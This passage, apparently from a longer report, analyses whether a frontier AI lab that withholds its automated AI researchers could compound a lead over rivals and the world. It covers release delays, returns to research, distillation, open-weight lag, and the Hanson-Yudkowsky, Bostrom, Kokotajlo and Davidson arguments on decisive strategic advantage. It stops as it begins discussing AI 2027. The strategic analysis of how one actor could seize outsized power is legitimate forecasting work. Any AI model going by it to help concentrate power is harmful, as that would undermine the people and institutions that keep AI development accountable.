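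The public had a short wait for GPT-5.6 because the US government asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to customers whom officials had cleared, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI released it to the public two weeks later, after the government approved, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's staff could presumably use GPT-5.6 well before any customer could.

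Safety work explains part of the other delays. OpenAI spent its six months with GPT-4 on safety research and testing, and it used much of its Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August to check new safeguards. Customers can't tell how much of a delay is for testing and how much is to give the lab an advantage. The lab may not separate the two either, since its researchers can use a model while colleagues test it.

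Google kept AlphaEvolve in-house for much longer than labs kept any of the chat models. It was also the system most directly useful for making training cheaper and chips better. One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the licensing argument, because a tool for improving AI systems helps a rival more than a general assistant does.

The table omits the models with the longest waits. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers in the form it tested, and Anthropic's "research" version of Claude had no public release date when it proved the Riemann hypothesis. An average based only on released models therefore understates how far ahead a lab's own researchers may be.

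## How does a lead grow when research automation is kept, and when it is sold?

A lab's lead may compound while only its own staff can use its newest model. How far a rival falls behind depends on how much the model speeds up the leader's research and how soon the rival gets a similar speedup.

### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. Each improves its AI by one unit a month, so the leader is three units ahead. When the leader reaches level 10, it builds an automated researcher that raises its pace to ten units a month. The follower is then at level 7 and can build the same system once it reaches level 10.

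If the leader keeps its automated researcher, the follower needs three more months to build its own. Meanwhile the leader gains 30 units and reaches level 40. Both labs then improve by ten units a month, so the gap stays at 30. The follower is still three months behind, but three months of research now produces ten times as much as before.

If the leader instead sells access after *d* months, with *d* no more than 3, it has gained 10*d* units by then and the follower has gained *d*. The gap is therefore 3 + 9*d* units, or 12 after a delay of one month and 7.5 after half a month. If the leader sells immediately, the capability gap stays at 3 units, but the follower can now cover it in nine days rather than three months.

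The automated researcher may help the follower less than it helps the leader, because testing ideas takes compute. Suppose the follower has less compute and reaches only five units a month with the same researcher. The gap then widens even if the leader sells the researcher immediately.

| What the leader does | Follower's pace with the researcher | Gap after a year | Lead in time after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
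| Sells immediately | 10 units a month | 3 units | 0.3 months |
| Sells after half a month | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 months |
| Sells after one month | 10 | 12 | 1.2 months |
| Keeps it | 10 | 30 | 3 months |
| Sells immediately | 5 | 63 | 6.3 months |
| Keeps it | 5 | 75 | 7.5 months |

In this example, a shortage of compute soon sets a follower back more than the leader's refusal to sell. After about five and a half months, a follower with immediate access but too little compute is further behind than one with ample compute that had to build its own automated researcher. Renting eases the shortage slightly because the rented copies run on the leader's chips, but the follower still needs compute for its experiments.

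Labs in 2026 tend to sell one model while their staff move on to the next. Suppose the leader's second automated researcher raises the pace to 20 units a month, its third raises it to 40, and the leader keeps each one to itself for a month before selling it. If both labs have equal compute, the gap grows from 12 units to 22 and then 42. The lead in time stays at about one month, because the follower is also moving faster. A lab that always sells after the same delay will end up with a lead about as long as the delay, but the gap in capability will keep growing.

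In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes the general point that AI systems which improve their successors would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all race more likely, though a wide gap isn't necessarily a decisive strategic advantage.

### How quickly could the pace rise?

The example assumes that each automated researcher produces progress at a fixed pace. After full automation, progress could instead keep speeding up or slow down, depending on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, a rival that repeats the leader's path three months later gets closer in capability. If *r* is exactly 1, the leader's software stays better by the same factor, and if *r* is above 1, that factor grows.

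The best-known estimates put *r* above 1, but they are very uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

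Chan and colleagues use these estimates to forecast the speed of software progress. In their model, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns *r* are λ divided by β. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4.

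With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. At today's pace, better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now. This assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

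On the same numbers, the leader's software would at first be about 1.6 times as good as that of a rival three months behind. If the rival stays three months behind on the same path, the leader's software would be about 14 times as good after 17 months. If quality here means efficiency, the leader would then get about 14 times as much research labour from each chip as the rival.

λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord restricts λ to 1 or less because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is still about 1.4, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. That would still be dramatic, so the uncertainty about *r* matters more.

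The historical estimates may also be too high because the labs' compute was growing rapidly at the same time, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips. They also measure research labour by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias the result either way. But most estimates leave out improvements that labs make after a model's main training, and including those would probably raise *r*.

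*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A lab that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more tasks, while if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if the returns on both are above 1.

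Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of how fast it has been improving differ by a factor of ten.

If a lab rents out a more capable model, customers can use it for harder tasks immediately. But if the lab makes the same model cheaper to run and keeps the price the same, customers get no more research for their money, while the lab can run more copies on its own chips. A lab could therefore sell every model it makes and still keep much of the gain from making them cheaper to run.

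### What could slow the loop?

More researchers don't help much if they have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so the 49% isn't an overall probability of runaway progress. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but the value of some methods only becomes clear at large scale.

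If experiments need to grow, keeping an automated researcher in-house gives the leader a smaller advantage over rivals with similar compute, because the leader would have more ideas than it could test. A follower with fewer chips would gain even less from renting one.

Ord uses "generation time" for the time one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps build. Some simpler models predict that progress would approach infinite speed by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round must take at least some minimum time, though progress could still accelerate enormously.

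Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If a full round of improvement takes six months, a leader that sells its new model after one month hasn't had time to build much with it. A short delay before selling helps the leader more if labs can improve AI in other ways, such as giving an existing model more training or writing better software around it, because those rounds might take days or weeks.

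Evidence from inside the labs shows a lot of automation but much less acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements, in which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI could finish that 26% instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger because AI also helps with the other work, but 1.35 times is still far from a tenfold pace.

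Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research in October. "End-to-end" means the whole process of making better AI, not just one task such as writing code. The report also says that parts of the work are being automated but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch reports that the model card puts Argon below Google's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research.

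In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

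Both statements could be true. AI could help a lab release four versions of one generation in five weeks without making each generation improve faster than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work done after the October report. But the report draws on measurements of the company's progress, so it is stronger evidence than a general remark in an interview. It suggests that automated research wasn't yet giving Google a compounding advantage in October, although another lab with better models or more automation might have been further along.

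### What rivals can copy

A rival can also learn from the leader without buying anything, and in the example this spillover has the same effect as a sale. If a follower with equal compute learns how to build the automated researcher after two months instead of three, the gap is 21 units instead of 30.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how much such learning helps companies with about a tenth of the compute of the frontier labs. In April 2026, these companies included many Chinese labs and makers of open-weight models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

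A shortage of chips can encourage a lab to find methods that need less compute, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek has done. But AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer labs discover new methods faster, and looks at whether they can catch up by copying.

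Other researchers can sometimes copy an advance quickly. A small academic team built a system almost as good as AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several labs produced their own within months. One reason may be that labs put more effort into an idea once they know it works.

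Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and they talk to friends at other companies. But frontier labs learn from poorer labs too, by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff. If both sides learn the same technique, a lab with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

Losing staff doesn't always stop a well-supplied lab from advancing. Before Gemini 4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement learning teams. It gave the lab zero chance of reaching the frontier again. Gemini 4 Argon then scored above Google's own trend, and Google cited extra compute as one reason.

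Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a new technique on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. In the example, the leader would gain 3 units in those three months at the old pace and 30 at the new one. Spillovers that take a fixed time therefore help rivals less as the leader speeds up, unless automation also shortens that time.

Epoch AI judges that copied ideas don't come close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they could simply copy successful methods.

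### How much distillation helps

Distillation helps poorer labs more than copied ideas do, because it lets them use the results of expensive training that another lab paid for. Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the smaller R1 models.

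The results depend heavily on the size of the new model. Active parameters are the internal numbers a model uses to produce each token. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and AIME is a school mathematics competition.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
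| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The medium-sized model kept most of R1's mathematical ability with well under half the active parameters, while the smallest lost more than half of that ability. These scores may overstate the distilled models' abilities, because developers can choose training data to suit particular tests. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse than the originals at recalling facts.

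Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a lab get close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation made compute four times as effective, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times as much to match the leader. This estimate is tentative and based on patchy evidence, and the reduction can be much larger for a lab that wants only one narrow skill.

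Even after distillation, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. In this training, the model tries tasks and learns from the results, and the lab has to build the tasks and pay for the attempts. An automated researcher would probably need more of this training than a chatbot, because good research involves choosing what to try and learning from failure as well as giving the right answer.

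### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed models. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that put the gap at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by Sebastian Raschka, uses Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to estimate that it was about three months by 3 December. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have narrowed. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier.

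Since Kimi is Chinese, the same comparison puts China's best model at most about three months behind the best American models on sale. The gap is longer in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

These comparisons use models that anyone can buy. OpenAI was experimenting with GPT-6 Astra at least 45 days before any outside customer could use it. If that delay is typical, Kimi was at least four and a half months behind what OpenAI's own researchers were using.

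If AI progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months could become a larger lead in capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at three months, the gap would be 35 points.

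The lag in months could also grow. In April, Epoch AI thought the capability gap between American and Chinese labs had stayed fairly steady because the compute gap had too. It saw reasons for the compute gap to widen, including American spending on data centres and limits on the chips China can buy. Automated researchers could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap doesn't change, because a lab with more chips can run more copies of a better researcher. Epoch AI described this effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

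### When the best model stays inside

Keeping the best model off the market hinders distillation, which is training on another model's answers, more than it hinders rivals' other ways of catching up. Rivals have to distill from an older or weaker model that the lab still sells. Selling only to chosen customers has a similar effect, unless one of them passes the answers on. Governments may also restrict distillation, but a lab that doesn't release its best model already prevents most of it.

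Rivals can't test an unreleased model to work out how it does something, but they can still copy some ideas if they learn what it can do. When OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, other labs learned that large teams of agents were worth pursuing, even though they couldn't use the model. A lab that wants to prevent this has to keep the achievement secret too, and give up the publicity that helps it attract investors and staff.

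Secrecy has less effect on staff moves. Employees who have worked with an unreleased model know more about it than any customer could learn by using it. Their knowledge becomes relatively more valuable to a rival that cannot buy access to the model, which gives it more reason to hire them.

A lab can't keep a capability scarce if another lab sells something similar. While Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the new model was almost as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, and that the UK's AI Security Institute rated it the best in the world at individual cyber tasks. OpenAI released a version to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests from users it hadn't vetted.

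Other companies could then use GPT-5.5 for their own research, or try to distil it, without access to Mythos. Anthropic's decision may have kept one dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it could hold rivals back only until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The leading lab's choice affects its lead much more if the next lab is a year behind, or if all the leading labs stop selling their best models at the same time.

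## Could one project out-innovate the rest of the world?

A lab can be far ahead of its nearest rival and still make only a small share of the world's discoveries. To dominate the world, it would need an advantage over everyone else combined, since the others could pool what they know or act together against it. People have argued since 2008 about whether one project could gain that advantage by improving AI in private. Much of the argument is about what a project loses when it stops trading with the rest of the world.

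### The case that it couldn't

In 2008 Robin Hanson debated this question on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their posts, with some later ones, are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements, which make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

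The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team had a long head start on the most powerful technology of the century. But its tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

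Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Progress in something as broad as intelligence comes mostly from many small innovations.
2. Any one project makes only a small fraction of them.
3. A project that trades with the rest of the world gains more than one that withdraws.
4. Better research tools speed up the rest of the world about as much as they speed up the project.

If all four are true, a project that starts small can't overtake everyone else combined, and one that hoards its discoveries will lose ground.

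There is decent evidence that innovations are mostly small. Hanson cites research on innovation that supports this, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he adds that academic progress, measured by citations to each paper, isn't lumpy in any field. History gives some support too. Hanson counts three events that greatly and lastingly raised growth rates: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were more widely spread each time, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily. Hanson calls this lesson weak, and three events are a small sample.

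Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar view because he expects a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Slightly worse AI would then already be widespread and valuable when the best AI arrived, so the rest of the world would be speeding up along with the leading project.

The weakest premise in Hanson's argument is that better tools speed up everyone. He assumes that a team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, because sales pay for its next project. But if the leading lab keeps its automated researcher to itself, the tool speeds up only that lab. Hoarding then fails only if the lab loses more from the lost trade than it gains from exclusive use.

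### Replies from Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky thought AI differed from Engelbart's tools because an AI's output could be a better AI. Building the mouse didn't change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI that improves its own design gets better at everything, including design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report in the same book, Yudkowsky asks what returns a system gets, in added intelligence, from using its intelligence to improve itself. He took human evolution as evidence that these returns don't fall steeply, since natural selection kept favouring larger brains despite their disadvantages. Hanson thought humans had outcompeted chimpanzees by accumulating culture, a way of sharing innovations that doesn't require a special brain design.

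Yudkowsky also argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they learned, because each would store it in a form the others couldn't use. Each would therefore do its own learning and keep its own improvements. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as they do in most technologies, and then to share a lot. Hanson was closer to the truth here. Models exchange work in ordinary text and code, and one lab's model can learn from another's answers through distillation. A lab in 2026 therefore has to make an effort to keep its improvements to itself.

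In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky described three ways the technology might develop. If progress is smooth enough, nobody wins outright even if everyone hoards. If it is steeper, a hoarder can pull ahead through compound growth, but a world that shares its technology stays balanced. If progress has sudden cliffs or is naturally hard to share, one participant can win even when the others share. That participant could leave a sharing agreement and do private research while still following everything the others publish. Yudkowsky expected cliffs in AI. Whether a lab keeps or sells its automated researchers decides the outcome only in the second case.

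Hanson worried that people could create a winner-take-all contest by expecting one. A lab that thinks its rivals are trying to dominate has a reason to stop trading with them, and the rivals may then conclude that the lab is trying to dominate too.

Bostrom relies more on timing. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "crossover" after which an AI system's own work drives most of its improvement. If the takeoff lasts months and the next project is years behind, as countries often were with nuclear weapons and rockets, the first project completes its takeoff before the next one reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades.

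The leading labs in 2026 seem to be much closer together than those countries were, and there is no public sign that any of them is years ahead. If the gap is three months, Bostrom's argument works only if the takeoff finishes in about that time or the leader first finds a way to lengthen its lead.

### Ahead without making most of the discoveries

A project may be able to get ahead of the rest of the world without out-innovating it. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project that hoards its discoveries can still use the ones others make public. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and one project makes 10 of them and hides them. After three years, the project has 300 new discoveries, though it made only a tenth of them, and everyone else has 270.

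Kokotajlo also argued that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have taken over the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the industrial revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

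Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time, which shrinks when rivals speed up too.

In an example with invented numbers, a project starts three years ahead when others make 100 discoveries a year, so it has 300 secrets. The world's total, including the project's own discoveries, then rises to 1,000 a year, and the project hides everything it finds for three more years.

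| Project's share of discoveries | Its secrets after three years | Public discoveries per year | Its lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 900 | 8 months |
| 30% | 1,200 | 700 | 21 months |
| 50% | 1,800 | 500 | 43 months |

If the project makes a tenth of the discoveries, it doubles its stock of secrets but still loses most of its lead. At ten times the old pace, Kokotajlo's rule calls for a lead of about three years, and the project would need to make 45% of all discoveries to keep a lead that long. That is almost as many discoveries as the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if it took place in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His lower figure could be right, because the example leaves out how secrets help a project find more secrets.

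A project that keeps its AI researchers to itself must also prevent leaks and fund its work. Kokotajlo notes that Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but they failed because people smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AIs do the research. Kokotajlo also thought investors or a parent company could fund a leading project for about five years, citing DeepMind, which was then losing around a billion dollars a year. That looks much harder in 2026, given how much the labs have committed to spend on computing.

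### How quickly could a small share become half?

Suppose a project does a share *s* of the world's research, and its research effort grows faster than everyone else's by *g* a year, measured as a continuous rate. The ratio of its effort to everyone else's starts at *s*/(1 − *s*). After *t* years, that ratio has multiplied by *e* to the power *gt*, where *e* is about 2.718. The project does half of the world's research when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

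ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / *g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Starting share | Years to reach half if *g* = 0.3 | If *g* = 1 | If *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

When *g* is 1, the ratio of the project's research to the rest of the world's grows by a factor of 2.7 each year. When *g* is 3, it grows by a factor of 20. At a *g* of 1, a project that starts with 1% of the world's research reaches 50% only 2.4 years later than one that starts with 10%.

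Rates like these are realistic if the comparison is with human researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year, and estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of about 1.5. A project that had all that growth to itself could increase its share from 1% to half in about three years.

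But Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each frontier lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. If that hundredfold rise took two years, the labs would gain on human researchers at a continuous rate of about 2.3 per year. If they all grew equally fast, none would gain on the others, so together they could end up doing most of the world's research without any one of them doing half.

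Selling lowers *g* because customers get more research done and the lab keeps fewer copies for itself. Suppose a lab owns all the world's automated researchers, which at first do 1% of the world's research. Their output grows 20-fold a year, while human research stays the same. If the lab keeps every copy, it does half of the world's research after 1.5 years. If it always rents out 30% of the copies, this takes 1.8 years, and if it rents out 40%, 2.1 years. If it rents out half or more, it never reaches half. The customers' rented researchers multiply as fast as the lab's own, and *g* falls towards zero.

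The lab could spend the rent on chips, which would make all its copies multiply faster. To reach a half share as early as a lab that sells nothing, the lab that rents out 30% would need to grow about 37-fold a year instead of 20-fold. That is a lot to expect from rent alone, unless investors won't fund the growth of a lab without customers. These figures also measure effort rather than discoveries, which would grow more slowly if the copies duplicated each other's work or had to wait for experiments.

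### What a closed data centre lacks

A lab that did most of the world's research would still depend on other people. In an older essay that Hanson brought into the debate, he warned against "dreams of autarky", or imagining future groups as self-sufficient. He wrote that small isolated groups get more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead. A frontier lab needs advanced chips, which take many companies in several countries to make. If it lost its suppliers, it could keep using the chips it owns for a while, so its software research would suffer slowly. A lab that rents its chips could lose them much sooner.

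Physical experiments also limit how fast some research can go. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

A closed lab could also run short of data. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that labs lack the data to let them practise most jobs. The internet has a lot of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a deal, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. A model that learns more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself.

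Reed doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data. A lab that simulates a job it doesn't understand can't tell whether its model is getting better at the job or only at the simulation. For example, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. And some data doesn't exist until customers choose between real products. Reed therefore expects broad superhuman ability to come only after labs have put AI to work throughout the economy and persuaded customers to share the resulting data.

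The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit this account, because a computer can check a proof without any customers. But a lab that won't sell its best model could still get data by paying nurses or factory managers to record their work, or by learning from the customers of a weaker model. Reed accepts that labs might enter industries one by one and do the work themselves. A future model might also learn new jobs very quickly once it started them, though Reed doubts that a lab could develop such a model without varied real problems to test it on. The shortage of data should harm AI research less than medicine or weapons design, because AI research consists largely of code and experiments on computers.

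Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a related case from economics in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that much growth comes from giving workers more equipment and from learning on the job. They conclude that AI that did ordinary work across the economy would be worth more than AI that only did research. They also think that fully automating research takes such a wide range of skills that AI will be doing many other jobs by the time it can do so.

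If Erdil and Barnett are right, a lab that sells nothing gives up the larger share of AI's economic value. It might still increase its lead over other labs, since research can matter far more to its position than to national income. But it would have less money for chips than a lab that sold AI to every industry.

### Software, technology and power

One project could out-innovate the rest of the world more easily in AI software than in technology as a whole. Only a few labs work at the frontier of AI, so one with a good automated researcher and plenty of compute could plausibly make half of the advances. To do the same across medicine, materials and manufacturing, it would also need laboratories and factories. A lead across all technology may be neither necessary nor sufficient for power. An overwhelming advantage in one military technology might be enough to dominate the world, and a lab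 that led in every science could still have its data centres seized by the local government.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Economies now grow at roughly steady percentage rates, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more workers, and a larger economy may grow at a faster rate. Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* scales the growth rate.

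Suppose two trading blocs follow this formula without trading with each other, and one starts with 60% of world output. The larger bloc's share rises to 67% by the time it has doubled in size, 75% when it has quadrupled, and 86% when it has grown tenfold.

A country with less than half of world output can't win this way if the other countries trade among themselves, because together they are the larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and with its allies it has more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. Ending trade would be costly, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if it cut every country's output by two thirds, their shares would stay the same, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

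Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling to them. Their AI might show German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories, and Germany would then have both the robots and the experience of making them. Research services can therefore spread physical technology even if no model weights leave the lab. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading.

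A company can stop its own sales more easily than a government can stop a whole industry's, but it starts much smaller. In Davidson's example, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years. He later added that a burst of software progress beforehand could make faster doubling more plausible. He thinks a company could outgrow the world but probably won't.

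In a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doesn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one.

### Does selling keep power divided?

During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap tends to be smaller if information leaks or if competitors share standards, need each other's products, own parts of each other, or can survive in different niches. It tends to be larger if resources are unequal, if past wins make future wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Frontier AI has some conditions of both kinds. Ideas leak and Google owns a stake in Anthropic, but compute is very unequal, and automated research could make past wins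 count for more.

Sales help keep the outcome multipolar by letting more people use automated researchers, but the seller can withdraw access. Suppose the lab that owns all the automated researchers rents out 60% of them. When the AIs do five times as much research as all human researchers, the lab does a third of the world's research. If it then cancels every contract and uses all the copies for its own projects, its share rises to 83%. Customers would keep the discoveries, products and factories they already have, so they wouldn't become powerless immediately. But they would have only human researchers, while the lab would be doing two and a half times as much research as before.

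A second seller makes it much harder for one lab to pull ahead by keeping its automated researchers to itself. If two labs each owned half of the automated researchers and rented out 60% of that half, either could raise its own share only to 42% by cancelling its contracts, and its former customers could try to rent from the other lab. This protection is weaker if the second lab has a much worse system or no spare chips, or if both labs stop selling at once.

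Customers are also safer if the seller needs something from them. A lab that cut off a chipmaker might lose its supply of chips, and one that cut off a foreign country might lose access to that country's factories. A hospital group has no such leverage, so it would have to rely on its contract, or on a law that makes the lab serve everyone on equal terms, as some countries require of railways and telephone companies. *How Lumpy AI Services?* lists the lack of such common-carrier rules among the factors that encourage very large technology firms.

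Sales alone can't keep power divided if one company could stop selling and no other supplier could replace it. Other actors also need the means to train or run a comparable system themselves, which takes compute and either their own research or published weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties and spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

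## What do scenario forecasts assume about hoarding and spread?

Forecasters who write out the next few years of AI as a story, with companies, dates and numbers, have to decide who has the automated researchers and when anyone else can use them. Only some of their conclusions depend on that decision.

### One company ahead

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the most detailed of these stories. Kokotajlo, who had proposed and then withdrawn the argument about hoarded discoveries, leads the project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. The story's leading lab is a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals are three to nine months behind.

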